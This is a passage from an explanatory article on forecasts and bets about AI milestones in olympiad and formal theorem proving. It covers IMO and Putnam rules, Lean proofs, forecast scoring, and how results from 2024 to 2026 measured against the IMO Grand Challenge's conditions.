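# Forecasts and bets on AI theorem-proving milestones and how they fared

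## Olympiads, machine-checked proofs and how a forecast is scored

Automated theorem proving is the use of computers to find proofs of mathematical statements, and researchers have written programs for it since the 1950s. Since 2019, researchers, mathematicians and traders have also forecast, and sometimes bet on, when an AI system will win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), match the best students in the Putnam competition, rewrite major theorems in a form that a computer can check, or do research mathematics. Some of the forecast dates have now passed. Judging the forecasts requires some knowledge of the two contests, machine-checked proof, and the arithmetic for scoring a probability.

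### The two contests

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, and each country may enter a team of up to six. Its *Regulations* (2025) set two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and four and a half hours to solve them, without books, calculators or computers. Each problem is worth 7 points, so a perfect score is 42. Contestants write proofs in their own language, and people mark them. A right answer without a proof earns at most 1 point, according to Epoch AI (2025), a research institute that tracks AI progress. Each day's problems usually run from easy to hard, so few contestants solve problems 3 and 6.

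A Jury of national team leaders chooses the medal cutoffs after the marking, so no score guarantees a medal in advance. The Jury may give medals to at most half the contestants unless two thirds of its members agree to go higher, and it must keep golds, silvers and bronzes close to the ratio 1:2:3. Gold should therefore go to about one contestant in twelve. Ties can change that share, because a cutoff cannot separate two people with the same total, and in 2025 the Jury gave gold to 72 of 630. *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) compares possible rules with the Jury's past decisions. According to its figures, the Jury gave medals to more than half the contestants every year from 2023 to 2026. The paper also describes a safeguard from 2015, under which the leaders vote on charts of medal numbers without seeing the scores behind them, to make it harder for them to favour their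 own teams.

The gold cutoff varies widely from year to year. The International Mathematical Olympiad's *Results* give it as 24 points in 2021, 34 in 2022, 32 in 2023, 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) give 29 for 2026. Four complete solutions earn 28 points, which would have won gold in 2021 but missed it by one point in 2024 and 2026. One British contestant in 2026 solved four problems completely, earned one point on problem 6, and won gold with 29. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025) show that another British contestant, with four complete solutions and no other points, won silver that year, 7 points short of gold.

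The medal cutoff depends only on how the students did, but people and AI systems find different problems hard. Epoch AI calls medals "a fickle metric" for that reason. A forecast that an AI will win gold is therefore partly a forecast of which problems the exam will include. Gold is easier for an AI when the problems suit it but are hard for the students, and the reverse can also happen.

The William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition, or Putnam, is a contest for undergraduates in North America, run each December by the Mathematical Association of America (MAA). Northwestern University's *Putnam Competition* (2025) describes two three-hour sessions, twelve problems worth ten points each, and a median score that is often zero. MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026) reports a median of 2 out of 120, an average of about 10 and a top score of 110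 among 4,335 students in the 2025 contest.

There are no medals here. The five highest-ranking students become Putnam Fellows, and the score needed for that moves even more than the IMO gold line:

- In 2024, according to MAA's *2024 Putnam Competition Announcement of Winners* (2025), the top score was 90 and fifth place took 80.
- In 2025, according to MAA's *2025 Putnam Announcement of Winners* (2026), fifth place took 99. A score of 90 would have ranked seventh.

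Putnam markers rarely give middling scores. Among the top 507 participants in 2025, only five answers earned 4 to 6 points, and nearly all the other submitted answers earned 0 to 3 or 9 to 10. The number of problems solved is therefore a fair guide to the score, though not to the rank. Kedlaya, who keeps an unofficial archive of the contest, posts solutions within days but generally receives the results in mid-February. For about ten weeks, an AI company can announce how many problems its system solved, but nobody outside the MAA can say where the system would have ranked.

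### Proofs for people and proofs for machines

An informal proof that the square of an odd number is odd fits in two sentences. An odd number has the form 2k + 1 for some whole number k. Its square is 4k² + 4k + 1, which equals 2(2k² + 2k) + 1 and so is odd. The reader fills in the algebra and the conventions, then accepts the proof or objects to it.

A formal proof spells the same argument out as code for a proof assistant, a program that checks every step. In Lean, the proof assistant that matters most for the forecasts, it can look like this:

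```lean
import Mathlib.Tactic

theorem odd_square (n : ℕ) (h : ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1) :
    ∃ m, n * n = 2 * m + 1 := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  use 2 * k * k + 2 * k
  rw [hk]
  ring
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement that if a natural number n equals 2k + 1 for some k, then n × n equals 2m + 1 for some m. The lines below are the proof. They take the k from the hypothesis, propose 2k² + 2k as m, replace n with 2k + 1, and leave the algebra to a command named `ring`. Larger theorems work the same way, with far more lines. The textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean* bases the approach on a result of twentieth-century logic, that most if not all conventional methods of proof reduce to a small set of axioms and rules.

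Commands such as `ring` are complex programs and may contain bugs. Each one must produce a complete low-level proof for the kernel, a small separate program that only checks proofs. A bug in `ring` may stop a proof from going through, but according to the Lean reference manual, it cannot make the system unsound.

When the kernel accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems in the file and its imports. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes the limits of this guarantee. An author can leave a gap with the placeholder `sorry`, and a later theorem that relies on the gap still shows a tick in the editor. A reader can find such gaps by having Lean list every axiom behind the theorem. A hostile author might also write code that tampers with the check itself, and the manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category.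 For high-stakes cases such as proof competitions, it recommends the tool comparator. A person writes the statement in a trusted file, and the tool then builds the submitted proof in isolation and checks that it proves exactly that statement.

Even then, one has to trust Lean's logic, the code of the kernel and the tool, and the person who wrote the statement. In practice, the statement is the weak point. Suppose someone had typed the hypothesis above as `2 * n = 2 * k + 1`. No whole number satisfies it, since the left side is even and the right side is odd. Lean would then correctly accept a proof that every such n has an odd square, as well as a proof that every such n equals 7, but neither would prove anything about odd numbers.

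A formal proof still needs human judgement, but less of it. Markers must read all of an informal proof, while a careful reader of a formal one can concentrate on the statement and the definitions it uses, which for an olympiad problem usually means a few lines rather than possibly hundreds. Some contests for AI are formal-to-formal, meaning the system receives the problem in Lean and must return a proof that Lean accepts. The IMO sets its problems in human languages, so somebody has to translate them for this format, and a bad translation can make a problem easier, harder or false.

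### Four kinds of forecast

A challenge with published rules need not include a numerical forecast. Its organisers describe a feat and its conditions, such as what the system receives, how long it has and who checks the result. For example, the IMO Grand Challenge of 2019 called for an AI that could win gold with formal proofs. Afterwards, one can judge little more than whether a result met the rules.

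The odds of a bet between two people show only whether each of them puts the probability above or below some threshold. Suppose Ann stakes $10 against Ben's $30 that something will happen by a given date. Ann expects to gain only if she thinks the probability is above 10/(10 + 30), or 25%, and Ben only if he thinks it is below 25%. The odds don't show how far from 25% their estimates are. Ann may believe 30% or 95%, for example. The odds are even less informative when a bet takes years to settle, because both sides may also be weighing interest on their stakes, reputation or the fun of betting.

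On a prediction market, the forecast is a price. A share that pays $1 if the answer is Yes, and nothing otherwise, should trade near 83 cents when traders as a group think Yes is 83% likely. Some platforms use play money, and others skip trading and combine their members' stated probabilities. Every question needs resolution criteria, the written conditions for Yes and No, and usually a resolution source, the body or web page used to decide the answer. Traders can predict an event correctly and still lose their bets if the criteria differ slightly from what they assumed.

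Expert surveys often report a median date. For one person, this is the date by which they think the event has a 50% chance of having happened. For a panel, it is usually the middle member's answer, which doesn't show how widely the answers vary. Three experts who say 2027, 2035 and 2080 have a median of 2035, and so do three who say 2034, 2035 and 2036.

A forecast can also be conditional. Before the 2025 IMO, Epoch AI gave AlphaProof, Google's system for writing proofs in Lean, a 70% chance of gold, assuming Google released its results. If Google hadn't released them, nobody could have scored the forecast.

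### Scoring a probability

The gold cutoff is a good neutral example because it involves no AI. Manifold's play-money market *What will be the cutoff for gold in IMO 2026?* listed the official IMO website as its resolution source. Traders put 93% on a cutoff between 28 and 34 in an earlier copy of the page and 83% in a later one. The cutoff was 29, so the answer for that range was Yes.

Surprise in bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. At 83%, that is −log₂(0.83), or 0.27 bits. A 50% forecast always scores 1 bit, 25% scores 2, and each further halving adds 1. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability of Yes and the outcome, counting Yes as 1 and No as 0. For an 83% forecast of Yes and a Yes outcome, it is (0.83 − 1)², or 0.029. Lower is better on both measures.

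The table also includes a baseline forecast. The gold cutoff fell between 28 and 34 in 15 of the 20 contests from 2006 to 2025, so someone who knew only that record might have given a 75% chance of a cutoff in that range.

| Probability given to a cutoff of 28–34 | Bits if Yes | Brier if Yes | Bits if No | Brier if No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% (earlier market price) | 0.10 | 0.005 | 3.84 | 0.865 |
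| 83% (later market price) | 0.27 | 0.029 | 2.56 | 0.689 |
| 75% (past record) | 0.42 | 0.063 | 2.00 | 0.563 |
| 50% (no view) | 1.00 | 0.250 | 1.00 | 0.250 |

Under both measures, a forecaster can expect her best score when she announces the probability she believes. Suppose she believes the probability is q and announces p. Her expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Her choice of p affects only the first term, which is zero when p equals q. Her expected surprise in bits is also smallest when p equals q.

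The Brier score and the logarithmic score, which is measured in bits, treat confident mistakes differently. If one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are 6.6 and 10.0 bits. The logarithmic score is therefore better suited to long shots, and several of the best-known forecasts about AI and mathematics were long shots.

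The earlier price scored better than the later one, but this does not show that the traders who moved it down were wrong. An event with a true probability of 83% does not happen about one time in six. A single result can be strong evidence against a forecast of 1% or 99%, but it is very weak evidence for choosing between 83% and 93%.

### Why one event cannot settle a median date

A median date gives the event a 50% chance of happening before it and a 50% chance of happening after, so the surprise is 1 bit either way. An event that arrives five years before the median doesn't refute the forecast, just as a coin that lands heads doesn't refute a forecast of 50% tails.

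Scoring a forecast requires the rest of the distribution as well as the median. Two people in 2022 might both give 2035 as their median, while one thinks there is a 25% chance of the event by the end of 2028 and the other thinks there is a 3% chance. If it happens in 2028, the first has a surprise of 2 bits and the second about 5, so the second was much more wrong even though their medians missed by the same number of years. When a forecaster published only a median, the gap in years is still worth recording, but it doesn't establish how good the forecast was.

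Many median forecasts can be tested together, because about half the events should happen before their median dates. If ten independent events were all forecast well, the chance that nine or more would happen early is 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. But forecasts about AI are not independent, since one burst of progress can bring several events forward at once. Counting only settled cases also biases the tally toward early events. In 2026, an event with a median date of 2040 has either happened early or not happened yet, so it can only be counted if it was early.

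### Milestones, 2019–2026

- 2019: IMO Grand Challenge
- July 2022: Liquid Tensor Experiment, completed in Lean (Johan Commelin, Adam Topaz and colleagues)
- July 2024: AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind), IMO 2024
- July 2025: OpenAI and Google DeepMind, IMO 2025
- December 2025: AxiomProver (Axiom), Putnam 2025
- 15–16 July 2026: IMO 2026, Shanghai

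## The IMO Grand Challenge and whether any result met its rules

Daniel Selsam, a computer scientist who worked on Lean, created the IMO Grand Challenge in 2019. The task was to build an AI that could win a gold medal at the olympiad. Selsam and the challenge's committee considered the olympiad perhaps the most celebrated mental competition in the world, and therefore a natural challenge for AI. They set no deadline and offered no prize money.

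According to Quanta Magazine (2020), the team planned to have mathematicians write detailed formal proofs of old IMO problems, extract the strategies behind them, and have an AI search for a combination that solved a new problem. The committee chose formal proofs to remove ambiguity about scoring. Jason Rute, a researcher in AI theorem proving, recalled that Selsam also considered proofs in ordinary prose hopeless for an AI and had said he would resign if one managed the task that way. Rute wrote this in *Current status?*, a discussion that Kevin Lacker opened in 2020 on the Lean community's public chat site.

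### The proposed rules

The IMO Grand Challenge committee proposed these conditions:

- The AI receives each problem in Lean and must return a formal proof.
- The Lean kernel must be able to check each proof within 10 minutes, which is roughly how long a human judge spends on a solution. There is no partial credit.
- The AI has 4.5 hours for each set of three problems, like a student, but may use unlimited computing power in that time.
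- The AI must be open-source, easy to reproduce and public before the first day of the IMO. It may not query the internet.
- Its score must be high enough to have won a human contestant gold.

Without partial credit, every score is a multiple of 7, so an AI needed five complete solutions to reach the gold cutoff in each year from 2022 to 2026. In 2026 a student could reach gold with four complete solutions and one point on another problem, but this option was not open to an AI.

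The release rule prevents developers from adjusting a system after seeing the problems, and it lets other people repeat the run. It doesn't set a date for the run, so someone could take a prover published in June and test it on the July problems months later.

The committee called the rules "only a preliminary proposal" and promised to seek broad agreement on how to write the problems in Lean. Rute (2020), in *Is this happening in 2020?*, asked which version of Lean entrants should expect and whether every problem would be a statement to prove. In 2021 Joseph Myers opened a discussion titled *IMO 2021*, where Selsam answered "Not this year" because his team was still busy with a new version of Lean. In August 2023 Buzzard, a mathematician on the committee, confirmed in Lacker's thread that it had done nothing in years. By then, some prediction markets had named the challenge as their resolution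 source.

Myers was not on the committee, but in January 2023 he suggested ways to fill the gaps in its rules. Entrants would finish coding and training before the contest and declare publicly that they were entering, so that they couldn't announce only the results that sounded good. Outsiders would be able to verify the marks, and independent people would agree on the Lean statements beforehand. The committee adopted none of this, but his list is a useful second test of the results, since a company can satisfy the written rules and still choose which runs to publish.

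### How to state an olympiad problem in Lean

Many olympiad problems ask contestants to determine something. Problem 6 in 2025, for example, asked for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that cover a grid in a particular way. Lean checks proofs of statements, so a request to find a number must first be turned into a statement. If that statement says only that a smallest number exists, a prover can prove it without finding the number.

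One solution, which Myers calls easy mode, is to write the answer into the problem statement. The AI then only has to prove that the answer is correct, whereas a student has to find it first. Buzzard pointed out that finding the right number may be all the work.

Myers prefers what he calls standard mode. In Myers's *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, a problem of this type has two gaps, one for the answer and one for the proof. A toy problem that asks which natural numbers satisfy n × n = n + n would look like this:

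```lean
import Mathlib

def answer : Set ℕ := sorry

theorem result : {n : ℕ | n * n = n + n} = answer := by
  sorry
```

The AI should replace the first `sorry` with `{0, 2}` and the second with a proof. But Lean would also accept a copy of the set on the left-hand side as the answer, because every set equals itself, so a person still has to decide whether the answer is a real one. *Compfiles*, a catalogue of competition problems in Lean, has a checker that prints each answer for a human to judge, which its developers intended as a possible grader for the challenge.

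Geometry was difficult for a different reason. Mathlib, the main library of definitions and theorems for Lean, lacked many of the concepts that olympiad geometry uses. Myers, who chaired the committee that selected problems for the 2024 IMO, translated the shortlist into Lean before the contest. He left out geometry because too many definitions were missing, as he explained in *IMO 2024 shortlist statments* (2025). He then began adding definitions to mathlib. By April 2025 he had submitted definitions for the centres of the circles that touch a triangle's sides, while angle bisectors, arcs and polygons were still on his list. Until the missing definitions are added, a Lean benchmark can include only the problems that mathlib can express.

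Even a problem that needs no advanced concepts can be awkward to state in Lean. Problem 5 in 2024 is about crossing a grid that contains hidden monsters, and Google DeepMind did not have a Lean version ready for AlphaProof on the day it received the problems. In *Suggested formalization conventions* (2025), Myers blamed the choice to fit the whole problem into a single theorem, and thought the translation quite straightforward if one could define the grid and the moves separately. Myers also pointed out, in *formal-imo (discussion)* (2025), a gap in Google's *The formal-imo benchmark*, a public collection of IMO problems in Lean. In November 2025, its entry for a guessing game from 2012 still had a placeholder instead of a statement.

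Myers published his conventions in January 2025 to try to settle such questions before the next contest. They call for standard mode, allow separate definitions, and exclude comments that might help the AI. They also cover traps in Lean, such as division by zero and 3 − 5 in the natural numbers, which both give 0 without causing an error. Other Lean users commented on the draft, including Eric Wieser of Google DeepMind, who objected that importing only the necessary parts of mathlib would make the files hard to maintain. Within three weeks Myers had switched to importing the whole library.

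His main argument was that if each company writes its own Lean version of a problem, nobody can tell whether one system did better because it was stronger or because it had an easier version. On 16 July 2025 he posted neutral versions of that year's problems in *IMO 2025 problem statements*. All five non-geometry problems asked for an answer, so the choice between easy and standard mode affected all of them. He added that companies reporting formal-to-formal results without a common version would deserve criticism.

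### AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 in 2024

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems in 2024, scoring 28 points, one short of gold. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2 worked in a specialised language for geometry. According to Google DeepMind (2025), experts first had to translate the problems by hand, and the systems needed two to three days of computation. Myers and Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist, marked the solutions.

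AlphaProof did not receive the answers to the "determine" problems. As Rute understood it, Google's Gemini language model suggested candidate answers, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one in Lean. Wrong candidates were quick to disprove, so the system could concentrate on the plausible ones.

In *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, which Wieser opened in 2024, Buzzard congratulated the team but asked whether it could claim a silver medal after taking three days over one problem. He wrote that students would also have solved far more with three days. The time alone would have disqualified the result under the challenge's rules, and Google had not released the system either. The geometry solution was also open to Myers's later argument that solutions like AlphaGeometry's count as informal, because they rely on diagrams to establish facts such as how the angles are oriented.

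### Gold in prose and in Lean in 2025

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both scored 35 points in 2025, exactly the gold cutoff. Each solved the first five problems, working entirely in prose.

The evidence for Google's score is stronger than the evidence for OpenAI's. Google entered officially, and Ammon News' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* reported that the IMO's committee graded and certified its results. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed the 35 points, and Google's system kept to the students' time limit. OpenAI did not enter but ran its model on the problems itself, and former olympiad medallists reviewed the proofs, according to MWN Lifestyle. Asher (2025) noted in *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal* that the model used no tools, internet access or Lean. OpenAI said the model worked under the same time limit as the students (*google and openai get 2025 imo gold*).

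Google and OpenAI could have worked in Lean. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the IMO had written to the company about two months earlier to invite it to a Lean version of the contest. Willison quotes him as saying that OpenAI declined because it was working on general reasoning in natural language.

Two other companies did use Lean: Harmonic, a start-up, with its system Aristotle, and ByteDance with Seed-Prover. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reported that Harmonic published formal proofs for five problems and that ByteDance solved four, a silver-level performance. Under the challenge's rules, Seed-Prover's four complete solutions were worth 28 points, 7 short of gold. Aristotle had enough for gold if all five proofs counted.

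Lean users examined Harmonic's files in *Harmonic*, a discussion that Alex Meiburg opened in July 2025, and questioned three things:

- The Lean statements included the answers. Tudor Achim, Harmonic's chief executive, explained that a separate system had proposed them and had given the prover no other help. AlphaProof had also used outside suggestions in 2024, so this alone is a weak reason to dismiss the result. But Achim would not say how the separate system worked.
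- Harmonic wrote its own Lean statements. Achim said that no official ones existed because there was no official AI competition. Myers replied that the IMO had been ready to provide Lean versions, until it emerged that all the companies it was dealing with wanted the problems only in English.
- The proofs of problems 3 and 4 used a command named `native_decide`. It runs a compiled program and accepts the output as true, so one has to trust Lean's compiler as well as the kernel.

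The use of `native_decide` matters most under the challenge's rules, because they require proofs that the kernel can check. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, reviewed each use of the command and judged it correct. Myers argued that the need for this review showed that the solutions were informal. Without problems 3 and 4, Aristotle has at most 21 points. Achim said that Harmonic could switch the command off with little loss of performance, which may be true but does not count as a contest result.

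### Perfect scores in 2026

In July 2026 Huawei announced that its system Celia had scored 42 out of 42, and Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the social network RedNote, announced the same score for its system dots-note-3.0. Only seven of the 666 students had perfect scores, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*. The companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit solutions within a set time. Xiaohongshu said that IMO organisers did the grading. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) adds that the company's staff could not give hints, edit answers or choose between several solutions. The ban on choosing is important because a person who picks the best of several attempts has helped solve the problem.

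Neither result met the Grand Challenge's rules. People marked the solutions without using the Lean kernel, and neither company had published enough technical detail for others to compare the systems' size, computing power or number of attempts. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that Xiaohongshu had promised to open-source dots-note-3.0 "in the near future". His article appeared on 22 July, a week after the first exam paper, so that release would come too late for the 2026 contest.

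Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, reported perfect scores for four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and the mathematics start-up Axiom. According to Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026), IMO organisers had no part in this test and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude did the grading, so Anthropic supplied both a contestant and the graders. Cline's *deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents* (2026) describes a more careful private test, in which the graders did not know which model had written each proof. Cline, which sells a coding assistant, reported a perfect score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a gold-level score for a DeepSeek model. Its graders marked against a rubric, so these results do not meet the kernel rule either.

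### The results against the rules

The table compares the main entrants on the rules where they differed. "Complete solutions" counts 7 points for each solved problem and nothing for partial progress.

| Entrant | Problems and proofs in Lean | Students' time limit | Open and public before day one | Points from complete solutions (gold cutoff) | Who checked the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | Yes, except geometry | No, up to three days | No | 28 (29) | Gowers and Myers |
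| Google's Gemini Deep Think, 2025 | No | Yes | No | 35 (35) | IMO coordinators |
| OpenAI's model, 2025 | No | Yes, by its own account | No | 35 (35) | Former medallists |
| Aristotle, 2025 | Yes, at least outside geometry | Unconfirmed | No | 35 (35), or at most 21 without `native_decide` | Lean, then Lean users |
| Seed-Prover, 2025 | Yes, at least outside geometry | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | 28 (35) | Lean |
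| Celia, 2026 | No | A limit of unconfirmed length | Unconfirmed | 42 (29) | IMO organisers |
| dots-note-3.0, 2026 | No | A limit of unconfirmed length | No | 42 (29) | IMO organisers |
| Axiom's AxiomProver, 2026 | Proofs only | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | 42 (29) | AI graders, in Das's test |

No entrant in the table met every rule. Aristotle came closest to the format the committee had in mind, but outsiders could not download and rerun it. AxiomProver also writes Lean proofs, and *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) cites a public repository of its work on the 2026 problems. But AxiomProver's users supply a problem in ordinary language and the system translates it into Lean, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). That is arguably harder than the original task, because the system must also write the Lean statement. It also removes a safeguard,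 since a system that mistranslates a problem may prove something easier.

*Magenta* (2026) describes a system that solves a problem in prose, then writes a Lean version and proves it. For the 2026 problems, its developers added a final judge that compared the Lean proof with the original problem and rejected solutions where the two did not match. They had Codex, OpenAI's coding system, score the results, and a former IMO medallist marked them separately. Because the system starts from prose and writes its own Lean statements, it does not meet the formal-to-formal rule.

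It is still unclear whether any open prover released before 15 July 2026 could have met every rule. The prospects looked poor a year earlier. In Myers's thread on the 2025 problems, Oktai Tatanov asked whether any open system could attempt the challenge, given that the usual benchmarks supplied the answers. A leaderboard for Putnam problems without answers had no entries. Rute replied that the developers of Kimina-Prover, an open system, had trained it to find an answer and then prove it. Other provers could use guesses from a language model, much as AlphaProof had done.

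A volunteer could test this without a new contest. They would take an open prover from before the 2026 IMO, disconnect it from the internet, give it neutral Lean versions of the problems, and allow 4.5 hours for each paper. Five proofs that passed the kernel check would satisfy the rules as written. In 2025 Rute expected such a run could be expensive and complicated, and he doubted anyone would try it.

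### The July 2025 argument over the rules

Google's gold-medal result started a debate about whether the rules still made sense. Kunvar Thaman opened the discussion *gdm claims gold medal* in July 2025 and wrote there that the result was impressive but did not qualify because the model was proprietary. Junyan Xu added that it had not used Lean and called the challenge "sort of dead".

A user named Ad Astra proposed relaxing the open-source rule and perhaps the Lean rule too. Ad Astra argued that the committee had never made the rules official, and that the Lean rule was meant to let outsiders verify the proofs, which IMO graders had now done for Google's. The user also suggested that Buzzard and his colleagues might test the model themselves, since Google planned to give some mathematicians early access.

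Thaman objected that nobody could waive agreed criteria after the event. Wieser pointed out that nobody was claiming to have met the challenge's presumed conditions, particularly the open-source one. He also thought the Lean community was biased and the wider public saw the formal requirement as a strange restriction.

Then Buzzard replied. He was interested in "promoting interactive theorem provers and open source methods", he wrote, and the intent of the challenge was "absolutely to demand" that entrants use both. ("Interactive theorem prover" is another name for a proof assistant.)

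Ad Astra was right that the rules had never been final, and the IMO's grading answered the doubt about whether Google's proofs were correct. But the grading did not make the result reproducible, because outsiders could not run the system again or see how many attempts it needed. Buzzard also wanted the Lean rule to do more than check answers. He wanted the challenge to encourage a particular kind of software, which a gold medal for proofs written in prose could not do. He was only one committee member, and his statement is not a formal ruling, but it agrees with the published text, and nobody in the discussion offered evidence that the committee had intended something looser.

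### The AIMO Prize

The Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad Prize (AIMO Prize), funded by the trading firm XTX Markets, has a similar goal. Under its 2024 terms, the $5 million grand prize goes to the first AI model that reaches the equivalent of IMO gold in a competition approved by the organisers. Unlike the Grand Challenge, the prize's proposed principles require models to take problems in the same form as human contestants and produce readable solutions that experts can grade by the usual olympiad standards.

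The organisers also run smaller progress prizes. The 2024 round ran on Kaggle, a data science competition platform, from 1 April to 27 June, with a prize pool of $1.048 million. The top five teams could share $253,952. The rest would go to the first team to score at least 47 out of 50 on both the public and private leaderboards, or roll over to the next year if no team did. Winners had to publish their code, methods, data and model parameters.

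The AIMO Prize dropped the Lean requirement but kept much of the Grand Challenge's commitment to openness. Under the 2024 terms, a company that kept its model secret could not win a progress prize. A gold-level IMO score earns the $5 million grand prize only if the model achieves it in an approved competition. It is unconfirmed whether the organisers had awarded the grand prize by October 2026.

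## Why formal provers were expected to win gold first

Others shared Selsam's doubt that an AI could win gold by writing proofs in ordinary prose. In the spring of 2025, a few months before OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so, many people in the Lean community still expected a formal system to reach gold first. They underrated large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, which learn to predict text from huge amounts of it.

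### What people expected before July 2025

The clearest statements come from a discussion among Lean users that began on 1 April 2025. Researchers had just tested public LLMs on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which has the same format as the IMO, and the models had averaged less than 2 points out of 42. Van Doorn (2025), in *Proof or Bluff*, took this as support for his view that complicated mathematical reasoning needs a trusted verifier such as Lean, though he was not sure how strong the argument was. Buzzard agreed and called a trusted verifier "a necessary tool" for further progress. Oliver Nash, who had worked on AlphaProof, also thought the best chances involved a proof checker, but warned against dismissing LLMs. He argued that many capable mathematicians without olympiad training would also do badly on the USAMO, so scores near zero carry little information.

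Traders made similar comments. On Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, one wrote, apparently in April 2025, that the best systems for proofs were those like AlphaProof, not LLMs. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher with a public wager on the question, recalled his reasoning in a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, written before the 2025 contest but years after his forecast. He had mainly thought that a traditional theorem prover might reach gold, probably in a year with a cutoff of 28 points or less. He had considered it very unlikely that an LLM could solve hard combinatorics problems, which tend to have unusual set-ups and few standard methods.

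Shortly before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* gave forecasts for LLMs alongside its 70% for AlphaProof. It gave a 60% chance that at least one LLM would solve three problems, but only a 5% chance that an LLM would solve problem 3 or 6 or find a notably creative solution to any problem. On 28 June, Jiang's *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (2025) predicted 8 to 21 points for the best general LLMs and at least 30 for Google's internal model, because Google had come so close to gold the year before.

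Some people doubted this. One Manifold trader, linking to OpenAI's September 2024 announcement of a reasoning model, argued that an LLM needed no special mathematical training, only more computing time on hard problems. In van Doorn's thread, Asher questioned the value of specialised engines when general LLMs were improving so fast, although he still expected formal methods to be necessary because LLMs would always make some mistakes. The best evidence against van Doorn's argument came within a day, when Jiang reported in the thread on 2 April that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored about 25% on the same USAMO.

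In May, Opt (2025) drew attention in *Diverse Inference and Verification for Advanced Reasoning* to a claim that a group of LLM agents had solved a 2024 combinatorics problem that AlphaProof had missed. On Metaculus, 15 forecasters gave a median date of 21 November 2025 for the question *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad*. The copy of their forecast is undated, but it put a quarter of the probability before 21 June 2025, so they probably made it before the contest.

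There is therefore limited evidence that people generally expected formal provers to win gold first. Most of the firm statements come from people who use or develop Lean and had reason to be hopeful about it. These statements don't show what researchers at OpenAI or Google expected.

### Why a proof checker looked decisive

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts at many problems and making high-scoring attempts more likely. Lean can score millions of formal proofs exactly without a person reading them, but there is no equivalent for proofs written in prose. According to Epoch AI, developers had trained LLMs largely on problems with short answers, such as a number, that a program can compare with the correct answer.

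That kind of training also rewards lucky guesses. Buzzard, citing the mathematician Daniel Litt, pointed out that guessing a number can be much easier than proving it right. An LLM could therefore do very well on tests with numerical answers but fail on the USAMO, where nearly all the marks are for the proof.

Errors in prose can also be hard to see. Jireh Loreaux, a Lean user, liked to ask LLMs for a proof that a sequentially compact metric space is compact, a standard theorem that must appear many times in their training data. They had always failed. When Kim Morrison tried Gemini 2.5, it derived the theorem from another true theorem, and the proof looked correct. She then asked it to prove that second theorem, and it relied on the first one. Each half was plausible, but the whole argument was circular. (By 17 April, a newer OpenAI model had produced a proof that satisfied Loreaux.)

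A checker also helps during the contest, because it makes repeated attempts useful. A trader on Manifold pointed out that a formal system could have a billion attempts, but nobody would grade even ten prose solutions. Suppose a system writes a correct proof once in every 1,000 attempts. In 3,000 attempts, it has about a 95% chance of writing at least one correct proof (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95), and Lean will identify it. A prose system with the same success rate would be just as likely to write a correct proof, but somebody would have to find it. If the system submitted one attempt at random, that attempt would still have a 0.1% chance of being correct.

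The last reason was that formal systems had narrowly missed gold in 2024, when only 58 of 609 students reached it, according to Google DeepMind (2024). In 2025 Lemmata's *AlphaProof and the IMO* tested LLMs on the 2024 problems, and at best they could solve the easiest one in prose. Lemmata would usually bet on a specialised system against a general one with the same budget, but its author saw ways for LLMs to catch up. (Lemmata and the Epoch AI article probably share an author, so they should count as one voice.)

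The formal route had known weaknesses. Buzzard mentioned the shortage of Lean proofs to train on. Lemmata discussed problem 5 from 2024, which involves crossing a grid of hidden monsters. A contestant can easily imagine a strategy for crossing the grid, but in Lean you have to define a strategy as a function that takes everything learned so far and returns the next path to try, and then define what it means for the strategy to guarantee success. Lemmata suggested that some problems of this kind might be easier for an LLM in prose than for a formal prover in Lean. An LLM could also draw on all the ordinary mathematics in its training data.

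### How AlphaProof finds a proof

Forecasters in early 2025 had to judge AlphaProof from a company announcement and a few talks. In April Douglas (2025), in *Talk on AlphaProof*, reported that the team hoped to publish its paper before the July contest. It came out in November. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe a system that treats proof as a game for one player. The position is whatever remains to be proved, and a move is a tactic, a Lean command such as `ring`. The player wins when nothing remains to be proved. Training has four stages:

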